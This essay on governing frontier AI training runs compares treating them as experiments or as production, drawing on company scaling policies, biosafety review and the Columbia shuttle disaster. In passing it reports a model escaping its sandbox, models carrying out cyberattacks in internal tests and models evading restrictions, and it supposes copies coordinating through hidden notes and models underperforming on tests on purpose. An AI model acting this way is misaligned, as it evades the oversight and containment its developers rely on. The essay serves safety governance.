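OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out safeguards for each stage of a model's life. The company contains models in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) during research, tests their alignment and watches them closely during internal use, and adds protections against misuse for external release. Containing models during research fits the view that training runs are experiments, since there is little need to contain something whose behaviour you can already specify.

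### Rules for pausing a run

Promises to stop training have held up less well than promises to test. In its first policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that 11 other companies later adopted similar frameworks, which also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. Google DeepMind's first framework was more flexible. If a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or take other steps such as developing more precise tests.

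Anthropic changed its approach in version 3 of its policy, early in 2026. The person who led the rewrite wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was committing to pause unilaterally under some conditions, and accepted that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. The current policy puts the company's recommendations for the whole industry in a separate section and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

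Critics saw this as abandoning the most important promise. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange between Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Calvin complained that version 3 drops the unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Both positions have some merit. If one company stops while its competitors continue, a less careful company may build the most capable model. But if the company can decide during a run whether its own stop rule applies, the rule provides little protection when stopping would be expensive.

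OpenAI's April 2025 framework distinguishes two levels of capability. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it, and OpenAI wrote that it would halt further development until it had specified those safeguards. This rule can stop training, but only after someone detects the Critical capability in a model that already has it or is close to it.

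The rule soon became relevant when, on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra and was pausing some of the work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). There had also been a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox.

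OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company as saying it would first do smaller-scale training and evaluations to assess the model's behaviour, validate its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment.

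A careful experimenter would proceed this way, though the smaller runs help only if a model's behaviour at small scale is a good guide to its behaviour at large scale. OpenAI also seems to have paused more by its own decision than because a rule required it. In a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, the company said it "wanted to take the time necessary" to meet its standards. By 1 September, after more tests, it had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

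On 7 August, OpenAI couldn't say whether a model it was developing had crossed the company's own most serious threshold. Finding out took more than three weeks of further work. A rule that required a definite measurement would have let training continue in the meantime, so it mattered that OpenAI treated "cannot rule out" as sufficient reason to slow down.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework that month and that its new monitoring added about 20 percent in compute overhead. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable.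 Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, but OpenAI doubts that AI developers can yet match their rigour, mainly because capabilities are hard to predict given "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

### A safety case that depends on limited capabilities

Anthropic's Risk Reports are the nearest thing to a published safety case for frontier models. The method in the Mythos Preview report has two parts. For a model to cause harm by itself, it has to attempt something harmful and the attempt has to succeed, so for any one opportunity

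risk = P(attempt) × P(success given an attempt)

Evidence about alignment bears on the first factor. Evidence about monitoring, security and the model's abilities bears mostly on the second.

Part of the argument is a forecast from earlier models. Anthropic would expect to have seen signs if its previous models had been pursuing dangerous goals, and it hadn't seen any. A new model produced by a similar process is therefore probably not pursuing them either. Anthropic gave this argument less weight for Mythos Preview because the jump in capabilities from the previous model was larger than usual. The forecast is weakest for models with large jumps in capabilities, which are the models most relevant to the claim that training runs are experiments.

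Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a longer argument of the same kind. It claims, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing. It lists as one limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after three of its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests.

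METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They did not think the report came close to ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Their review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

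A safety case of this kind is vulnerable to an unexpected jump in capabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 10 percent chance of attempting something harmful, and that an attempt has a 1 percent chance of succeeding because the model usually can't get past the safeguards. The risk is 0.1 percent. If the next model is equally well aligned but its attempts succeed 30 percent of the time, the risk is 3 percent, thirty times as high. If the original risk had been low because of alignment instead, with a 0.1 percent chance of an attempt and near-certain success, better capabilities could hardly have raised it.

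A company can guard against this by measuring capabilities again before it relies on the old conclusion, but the measurements may be ambiguous. Anthropic's report also covers the danger that AI speeds up AI research. The company expects this to become a concern when progress is about twice as fast as it was before AI began to help. In August it judged, with less confidence than before, that its models had not reached that point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more internal data than the October review had. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

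## Which framing fits procedural safety controls better

Whichever description of training is right, the safety procedures that usually go with it still have to catch a dangerous model in time and at a reasonable cost.

### Two sets of controls

A hazardous experiment usually has a written protocol with stop rules, an outside hazard review before it starts, and staged increases in scale. Because the scientist doesn't yet know the properties of what she is making, she chooses containment strong enough for the worst result the reviewers consider plausible.

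A manufacturer starts with a process that has already worked. The manufacturer sets permitted ranges for measurements, requires approval for changes, tests products before release, and regularly audits whether workers follow the standard procedures. If a measurement falls outside its range, someone files a deviation report and looks for the cause.

The experimental controls rely heavily on judgement. A reviewer can object to a plan that breaks no rule, which helps when nobody can predict everything that might go wrong. But she may also be mistaken or too friendly with the applicant. Anyone who applies a permitted range gets the same answer, but the range covers only the quantities that somebody decided to measure.

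AI companies already take measures from both lists. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic commits to reporting noteworthy departures from its stated safety practices and to hiring an outside reviewer about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures. The reviewer looks at compliance rather than outcomes, so the company could pass the review in a year when it trained a dangerous model.

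Anthropic's May 2025 policy was more like a laboratory protocol. The company promised to practise responding to incidents, including by pausing training. If a model fell just short of a danger threshold, the official in charge of the policy could limit the next increase in compute to less than the usual fourfold step. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the 2026 rewrite removed the measures that kept the company physically able to pause. The objection is serious because a company that has never practised stopping may find it hard to stop in an emergency.

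### Biosafety committees

Biology has a well-developed system for reviewing hazardous experiments before they start. American scientists whose recombinant DNA work falls under the National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines need to involve an institutional biosafety committee. The guidelines grew out of the Asilomar conference, which the Future of Life Institute cited when explaining its proposed pause.

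Training slides from the University of Oregon describe six categories of experiment, with stricter review for riskier work. The most hazardous experiments need approval from both the local committee and the NIH's director. Many others need only the committee's approval before they start. Scientists running less risky experiments only have to notify the committee when they begin, and the safest experiments are exempt.

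Approval covers only the work that the committee has seen. According to the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026), a lead researcher must notify the biosafety officer and get approval before changing her research. Factories control changes in much the same way, so even this model of experimental review includes a procedure from the production list.

Reviewers can have conflicts of interest. NIH's *Tool for the Self-Assessment of the Institutional Biosafety Committee* (2009) includes a question about how a committee handles members with a personal or financial stake in a project under review. An internal committee at an AI company would face this problem with almost every flagship run, because its members' jobs and the value of their shares may depend on the model.

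Anthropic (2023) loosely modelled the safety levels in its first policy on the US government's biosafety levels, but noted that the highest biosafety levels include specific pathogens that already exist, while its own higher levels were for systems nobody had built. A biosafety committee can usually look up the organism and choose containment to match, but a committee reviewing a training run could look up only the previous model and would have to forecast how much more dangerous the next one might be.

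The argument for governing training as an experiment assumes that the reasons for precautions in other experiments also apply to training. Biosafety review is worth the delay because an organism can infect someone or escape while the work is under way. Anthropic's first policy made a similar case for AI by distinguishing the risks of using a model from the risks of merely having one, which someone might steal or which might escape during internal use. The OpenAI model that reportedly escaped its sandbox in 2026 made this concern less hypothetical. The assumption is therefore reasonable for frontier runs, especially when they include reinforcement learning with access to tools, but not for the thousand tiny models that Marin trained to choose its data, which would belong in the exempt category.

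### When the word "experiment" weakens supervision

Calling work an experiment can also help people avoid supervision. European law exempts much research and development until a product reaches the market, and a lead researcher can claim that she needs freedom to follow up surprising results. She may not see a mid-run change as a departure from a plan. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team improved its model during the run, which is normal in research but would usually require approval in a factory.

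Anthropic's July 2026 policy contains a small example of how the word "experiment" can soften a commitment. The company wants outside experts to review its Risk Reports publicly, but requires this only in certain circumstances. It points out that no established organisations or procedures exist for such reviews and writes that "we are approaching it as an experiment". That is a fair description of something new, but it also leaves the company considerable freedom over how the practice develops.

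Biosafety rules show that experimental work doesn't have to involve this much discretion. The lead researcher proposes the work, but a committee approves it, and exemptions apply to defined kinds of experiment rather than to anyone who claims to be doing research. The committee still relies on her reports, however, and may not learn of a change she fails to mention.

### The Space Shuttle as an operational vehicle

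The Space Shuttle shows how treating something as production can narrow people's attention. When Columbia landed from the programme's fourth mission on 4 July 1982, President Reagan declared that the shuttles would be "fully operational" from the next flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives two reasons for declaring this so early, neither of which concerned how well engineers understood the vehicle. NASA hoped for quick approval of a space station, which would not move forward while the Shuttle was considered developmental, and Europe's Ariane rocket was competing for commercial launches.

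In practice the Shuttle was still in its early flight-test stage. In 1975 NASA had projected that preparing a returned orbiter for its next flight would take 10 working days, but by the end of 1985 the average was 67 days. Operators were learning about the vehicle's weaknesses from each flight while trying to meet an ambitious schedule.

One weakness was the foam insulation on the external fuel tank. The original specification didn't allow the tank to shed debris that could endanger the orbiter. Debris struck Columbia on its first flight anyway, and workers had to replace more than 300 of its heat-resistant tiles. As the shuttles kept landing safely, NASA came to regard foam strikes as a maintenance problem. It classified them as "in-family", a term for problems already experienced, analysed and understood. But according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA didn't understand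 why the foam came off.

Some of the largest pieces came from a fixture called the left bipod ramp, which had lost foam on at least six flights before Columbia's last. Nobody noticed two of those losses at the time. If each loss had a 20 percent chance of destroying the orbiter, four in a row would still end safely about 41 percent of the time, so the four safe landings after known losses were weak evidence of safety. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA nevertheless treated anomalies without catastrophic results as data that justified further flights.

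In October 2002, foam from the ramp hit one of the boosters during a launch of the shuttle Atlantis. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the foam loss as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required someone to resolve it or prove it harmless before the next launch. Managers instead asked for a study of the cause and eventually postponed the deadline until after two more flights, the second of which was Columbia's. Foam from the same ramp hit Columbia 81.9 seconds after launch on 16 January 2003, and the orbiter broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. NASA had never tested what would happen if this foam hit the front edge of a wing.

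This last strike did receive the more serious label, "out-of-family". According to a NASA case study (2011), standing procedures for such unfamiliar problems called for a Tiger Team, a group with clearly defined roles and responsibilities. NASA did not follow them, and the engineers who analysed the strike became a Debris Assessment Team without Tiger Team status.

The Board's executive summary, which Spaceflight Now reproduces, lists the mischaracterisation of the shuttle as "operational" as only one of several organisational causes of the disaster, alongside others such as tight resources and schedule pressure. Strict production rules might have saved Columbia, since a manufacturer that enforced the original specification would have grounded the shuttles until it fixed the foam. Engineers did expect trouble, but they saw so many anomalies on each mission that one more was not in itself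 a warning. A team that regards its training run as an experiment could get used to surprises in the same way.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that people should regard all human spaceflight as "a developmental activity", but it recommended controls from both lists. It wanted NASA to search relentlessly for hidden hazards and to make sure unforeseen events would not kill the crew. It also wanted NASA to bar unwarranted departures from design standards and to set up a technical authority independent of the people managing cost and schedule.

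AI developers could repeat the mistake with models that misbehave without doing damage. Suppose a model gets around a restriction and the company classifies this as familiar behaviour. When the next model does something slightly worse, staff will compare it with the last incident rather than with the original rule. The next model may also be much more capable, so the harmless outcome of the earlier incident is little evidence of what the new model could do.

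### One run under both regimes

Suppose a company plans a flagship training run with five times the compute of the last one and a new mix of reinforcement learning tasks. The previous model scored 35 percent on a test of a hazardous skill, such as breaking into a simulated corporate network. The company's forecasters are 90 percent confident that a checkpoint halfway through the new run will score between 40 and 55 percent. The company designed its security for models that score up to 60 percent.

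In Case A, the checkpoint scores 70 percent. In Case B, it scores 48 percent on the same test and all its scores are within their forecast ranges, but the model has acquired an ability that nobody tested for. It leaves notes in shared files, which other copies of the model find and use to coordinate their work.

| Case and regime | Who must act | When | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, production | The test engineer files a deviation report and a quality manager investigates | Within days, perhaps while training continues | A score outside the 40 to 55 percent range |
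| A, experiment | The lead researcher stops the run and a review committee decides whether it may resume | Immediately | A score above the 60 percent stop limit |
| B, production | Nobody | No deadline | None, because every score is in range |
| B, experiment | Anyone who notices the notes tells the committee | Whenever someone notices | Records of what the model did |

The result in Case A is unlikely to be due to chance. If the test has 200 independent questions, a model with a true success rate of 55 percent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring 70 percent or higher. The score is also 22.5 points above the middle of the forecast range, three times the distance from the middle to the edge. The investigators should therefore suspect a problem with either the forecast or the test. Some test questions may have leaked into the new training data, so the investigators should repeat the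 test with new questions.

Production controls work well in Case A if the company has set an upper limit and made someone responsible for enforcing it. But manufacturers often want high scores, and a commercial team might see 70 percent as a sign of a better product. A release test won't help if someone steals the model or it escapes before release. The procedure also needs to specify whether training may continue during the investigation.

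The experimental controls stop the run at once if the protocol sets a numerical limit. If the protocol instead tells the researcher to stop for "concerning results", she can argue that the experiment was supposed to produce surprising scores. A fixed limit can also miss unexpected scores below it. A score of 58 percent would be higher than forecast but would not trigger the stop rule, although it would fall outside the production range.

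In Case B, an engineer may find the notes while investigating something else, but the production regime's deviation report has no category for her finding. Release tests will also miss the ability because they measure the same known skills. The stop rule in the experimental protocol doesn't cover the ability either. The main advantage of the experimental regime is containment, which limits what the copies can do together whether or not anyone has noticed the ability.

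A protocol can improve the odds of noticing an unfamiliar ability by requiring staff to read a random sample of the model's work. If the notes appear in one record out of every 1,000, reading 500 records gives about a 39 percent chance of finding at least one, and reading 3,000 gives about 95 percent. Staff also have to realise that the notes matter. Another AI model could read far more records, but it might overlook the ability for the same reason the original tests did.

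### Controls that depend on the run

A company or regulator could set the controls for each training run according to how far it departs from earlier runs and how accurate the developer's forecasts have been. Before the run starts, the developer would list what had changed, including compute, data, reinforcement learning tasks and the tools available to the model. It would also register a forecast, with a tolerance, for each hazardous-skill test.

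If a run closely resembled earlier ones and past forecasts had been accurate, standard procedures and release tests would be enough. If the run differed greatly from earlier ones or past forecasts had been poor, it would need outside hazard review before launch, stronger containment and more frequent tests. During any run, a result beyond its tolerance would automatically trigger a review, and people outside the training team would decide whether training could continue.

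The hypothetical run would be under the stricter controls from the start because its compute and reinforcement learning mix are both new. In Case A, the result would trigger a review even if the training team considered it good news. Case B would still not trigger an automatic review, but the outside reviewers would have chosen the containment with unknown abilities in mind.

Anthropic's earlier rules are a partial precedent. Its May 2025 policy required a comprehensive assessment if a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last model assessed this way, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time for those improvements because it had no good measure of their effect. If effective compute in the invented run rose in proportion to the number of operations, the fourfold rule would require an assessment 80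 percent of the way through. The halfway test comes much sooner, at two and a half times the predecessor's compute.

The forecasting part of Anthropic's system was less successful. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the planned sixfold safety buffer between a warning sign and a dangerous capability. The company couldn't predict the buffer confidently with its techniques, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. It thought this posed minimal risk at the time but that quantitative predictions might become necessary. Its May 2025 policy called for only informal forecasts of how test results would change before the next assessment. For public releases, the July 2026 policy calls for a separate risk analysis if the company judges that a model is "significantly more capable" than those it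 has already analysed. That judgment is harder for an outsider to check than a fourfold rule.

The EU's Code of Practice, another precedent, reduces some duties for models that resemble ones already assessed. According to the reference article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company can avoid independent external evaluation if it demonstrates that its model is "similarly safe" to another that has been shown to comply. The company may also be exempt from publishing certain summaries, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

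This saves effort on models that add little risk, but similarity is judged partly by benchmark scores. In Case B, the new model has a new ability but could still look similar to an older one that scored about the same. Similar scores are better evidence if the training recipe is similar too. Even then, a seemingly small change can have large effects, as OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o showed.

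### Stating the assumptions

The usefulness of a forecast range depends on the assumptions behind it. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that developers should have to publish these assumptions and justify them to outside experts. For tests of an existing model, the assumptions include that the developer has considered every relevant way the model could cause harm and that its testers have brought out the model's full abilities. They also include that the tests are valid substitutes for the real danger, meaning that a model that fails a test can't do the dangerous thing by some other route.

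Forecasts about future models need further assumptions. Developers often look for precursors, simpler abilities that they expect a model to acquire before a dangerous one. This works only if the precursor is necessary for the dangerous ability and appears early enough for someone to notice it and stop. Barnett and Thiergart point out that both abilities might instead arise together from a common cause. Developers also need to track everything that could improve the model, including data quality and architecture changes, and they need a forecasting method accurate enough to rely on.

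The invented run's forecast assumes, for example, that the new reinforcement learning mix won't speed up progress much more than the trial runs suggested. The score in Case A would contradict this. If the developer had also declared that its tests covered every important way that copies of the model could work together, the notes in Case B would contradict that assumption even though every score was in range. The protocol could require a review whenever anyone found evidence against a declared assumption, which would give the engineer who noticed the notes a formal reason to report them.

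Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to halt development if a developer can't adequately justify its assumptions, even if no test has found a dangerous ability. They think some assumptions about people deliberately misusing models may be justifiable, but several about models acting autonomously currently aren't. Applied strictly, their rule would therefore come close to a moratorium on the most capable models. Someone who rejects a moratorium could still adopt the disclosure requirement and respond to a weak justification with stronger containment or a smaller increase in scale.

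Building a forecasting record will also take time. A developer whose 90 percent ranges actually contain the result only 80 percent of the time would still have about a 33 percent chance of being right on five flagship runs in a row, so five successes don't show that the ranges are accurate. Forecasts for trial runs and small updates can supply more data, but they are weaker evidence about a run much larger than any before it. Barnett and Thiergart add that models may become dangerous before developers have trained enough generations to establish a track record.

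### Objections to the mixed approach

Automatic reviews could be expensive. At $2 per chip-hour, leaving 50,000 chips idle for three days would cost $7.2 million, although the company could use some of them for other work. False alarms would be common if the developer paused whenever any result fell outside its forecast range. With 20 independent tests and accurate 90 percent ranges, this would happen in about 88 percent of runs. The developer could reduce false alarms by reserving automatic pauses for unexpectedly high scores on the most dangerous skills. With three such tests and a 5 percent chance of exceeding each upper limit, about 14 percent of runs would trigger a pause.

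Unexpectedly low scores should still prompt an investigation, though perhaps not a pause. The testers may have failed to bring out the model's abilities, or the model may have deliberately underperformed.

A company that pauses may also fall behind less careful competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind doubted that any one company could slow down without regulation. This competitive risk is a stronger objection to a voluntary rule than to a law that covers every frontier developer.

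A developer might try to game the system by making its forecast so wide that no result could fall outside it. One way to discourage this is to score a 90 percent range with

penalty = width of the range + 20 × distance outside it

A forecast of 40 to 55 percent has a penalty of 15 if the model's score falls within that range, but 315 if the model scores 70 percent. A forecast of 20 to 90 percent has a penalty of 70 in both cases. Over many forecasts, a developer gets the lowest average penalty by giving its honest range.

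Under the mixed approach, a wide forecast should lead to stricter controls, because it means the developer doesn't know what the run will produce. A developer that shifts the whole forecast upwards to avoid exceeding it should have to put the safeguards for that higher score in place before launch. It could still lower the score by deliberately testing the model badly. Bad testing can also be accidental. Anthropic found that some of its own evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Independent testers would make both deliberate and accidental bad testing less likely.

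Companies will want to keep their forecasts and training changes secret, partly because they could help competitors. Reviewers can see confidential material without publishing it, and Anthropic's July 2026 policy provides for outside reviewers to receive a nearly unredacted Risk Report. But it sets a 30-day target for their comments, which is too slow for a decision during a run that may last only a few months. A regulator would probably need reviewers who already knew the developer's systems and could respond within a day or two. The longer those reviewers worked with one company, the more carefully the regulator would have to guard against conflicts of interest.

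No forecast or tolerance can cover a danger that nobody has thought to test for. Containment helps, but it has limits. The forum post *Breaking down the training/deployment dichotomy* points out that some models already interact with the real world during training, which can teach them abilities that would be much harder to acquire in isolation. Its author also thinks that securely containing very powerful systems during training is probably infeasible. If so, the mixed approach might allow a run that no available containment could make safe, so the hazard review would need the power to refuse permission, not just to add conditions.

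Finally, someone could object that once a developer has specified all these controls, the run's label no longer matters. *Breaking down the training/deployment dichotomy* makes a similar point about "training" and "deployment", and recommends basing arguments on specific properties, such as whether mistakes have serious consequences or the model is isolated. That advice works well here, because a rule that requires review after a fourfold increase in compute applies equally whether the run is called an experiment or production.

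But written rules never cover every case, and people use labels to decide what to do in the rest. NASA paid less attention to foam strikes because it classed them as "in-family", even though the specification still prohibited the debris. An engineer might find an untested ability halfway through a training run. If her colleagues consider the run routine production, she may have to prove that the ability is dangerous before anyone will stop. If they consider it an experiment with an unknown product, they are more likely to expect the training team to show that it is safe to continue. A developer can reduce the label's influence by deciding in advance who has to prove what when something unexpected happens.
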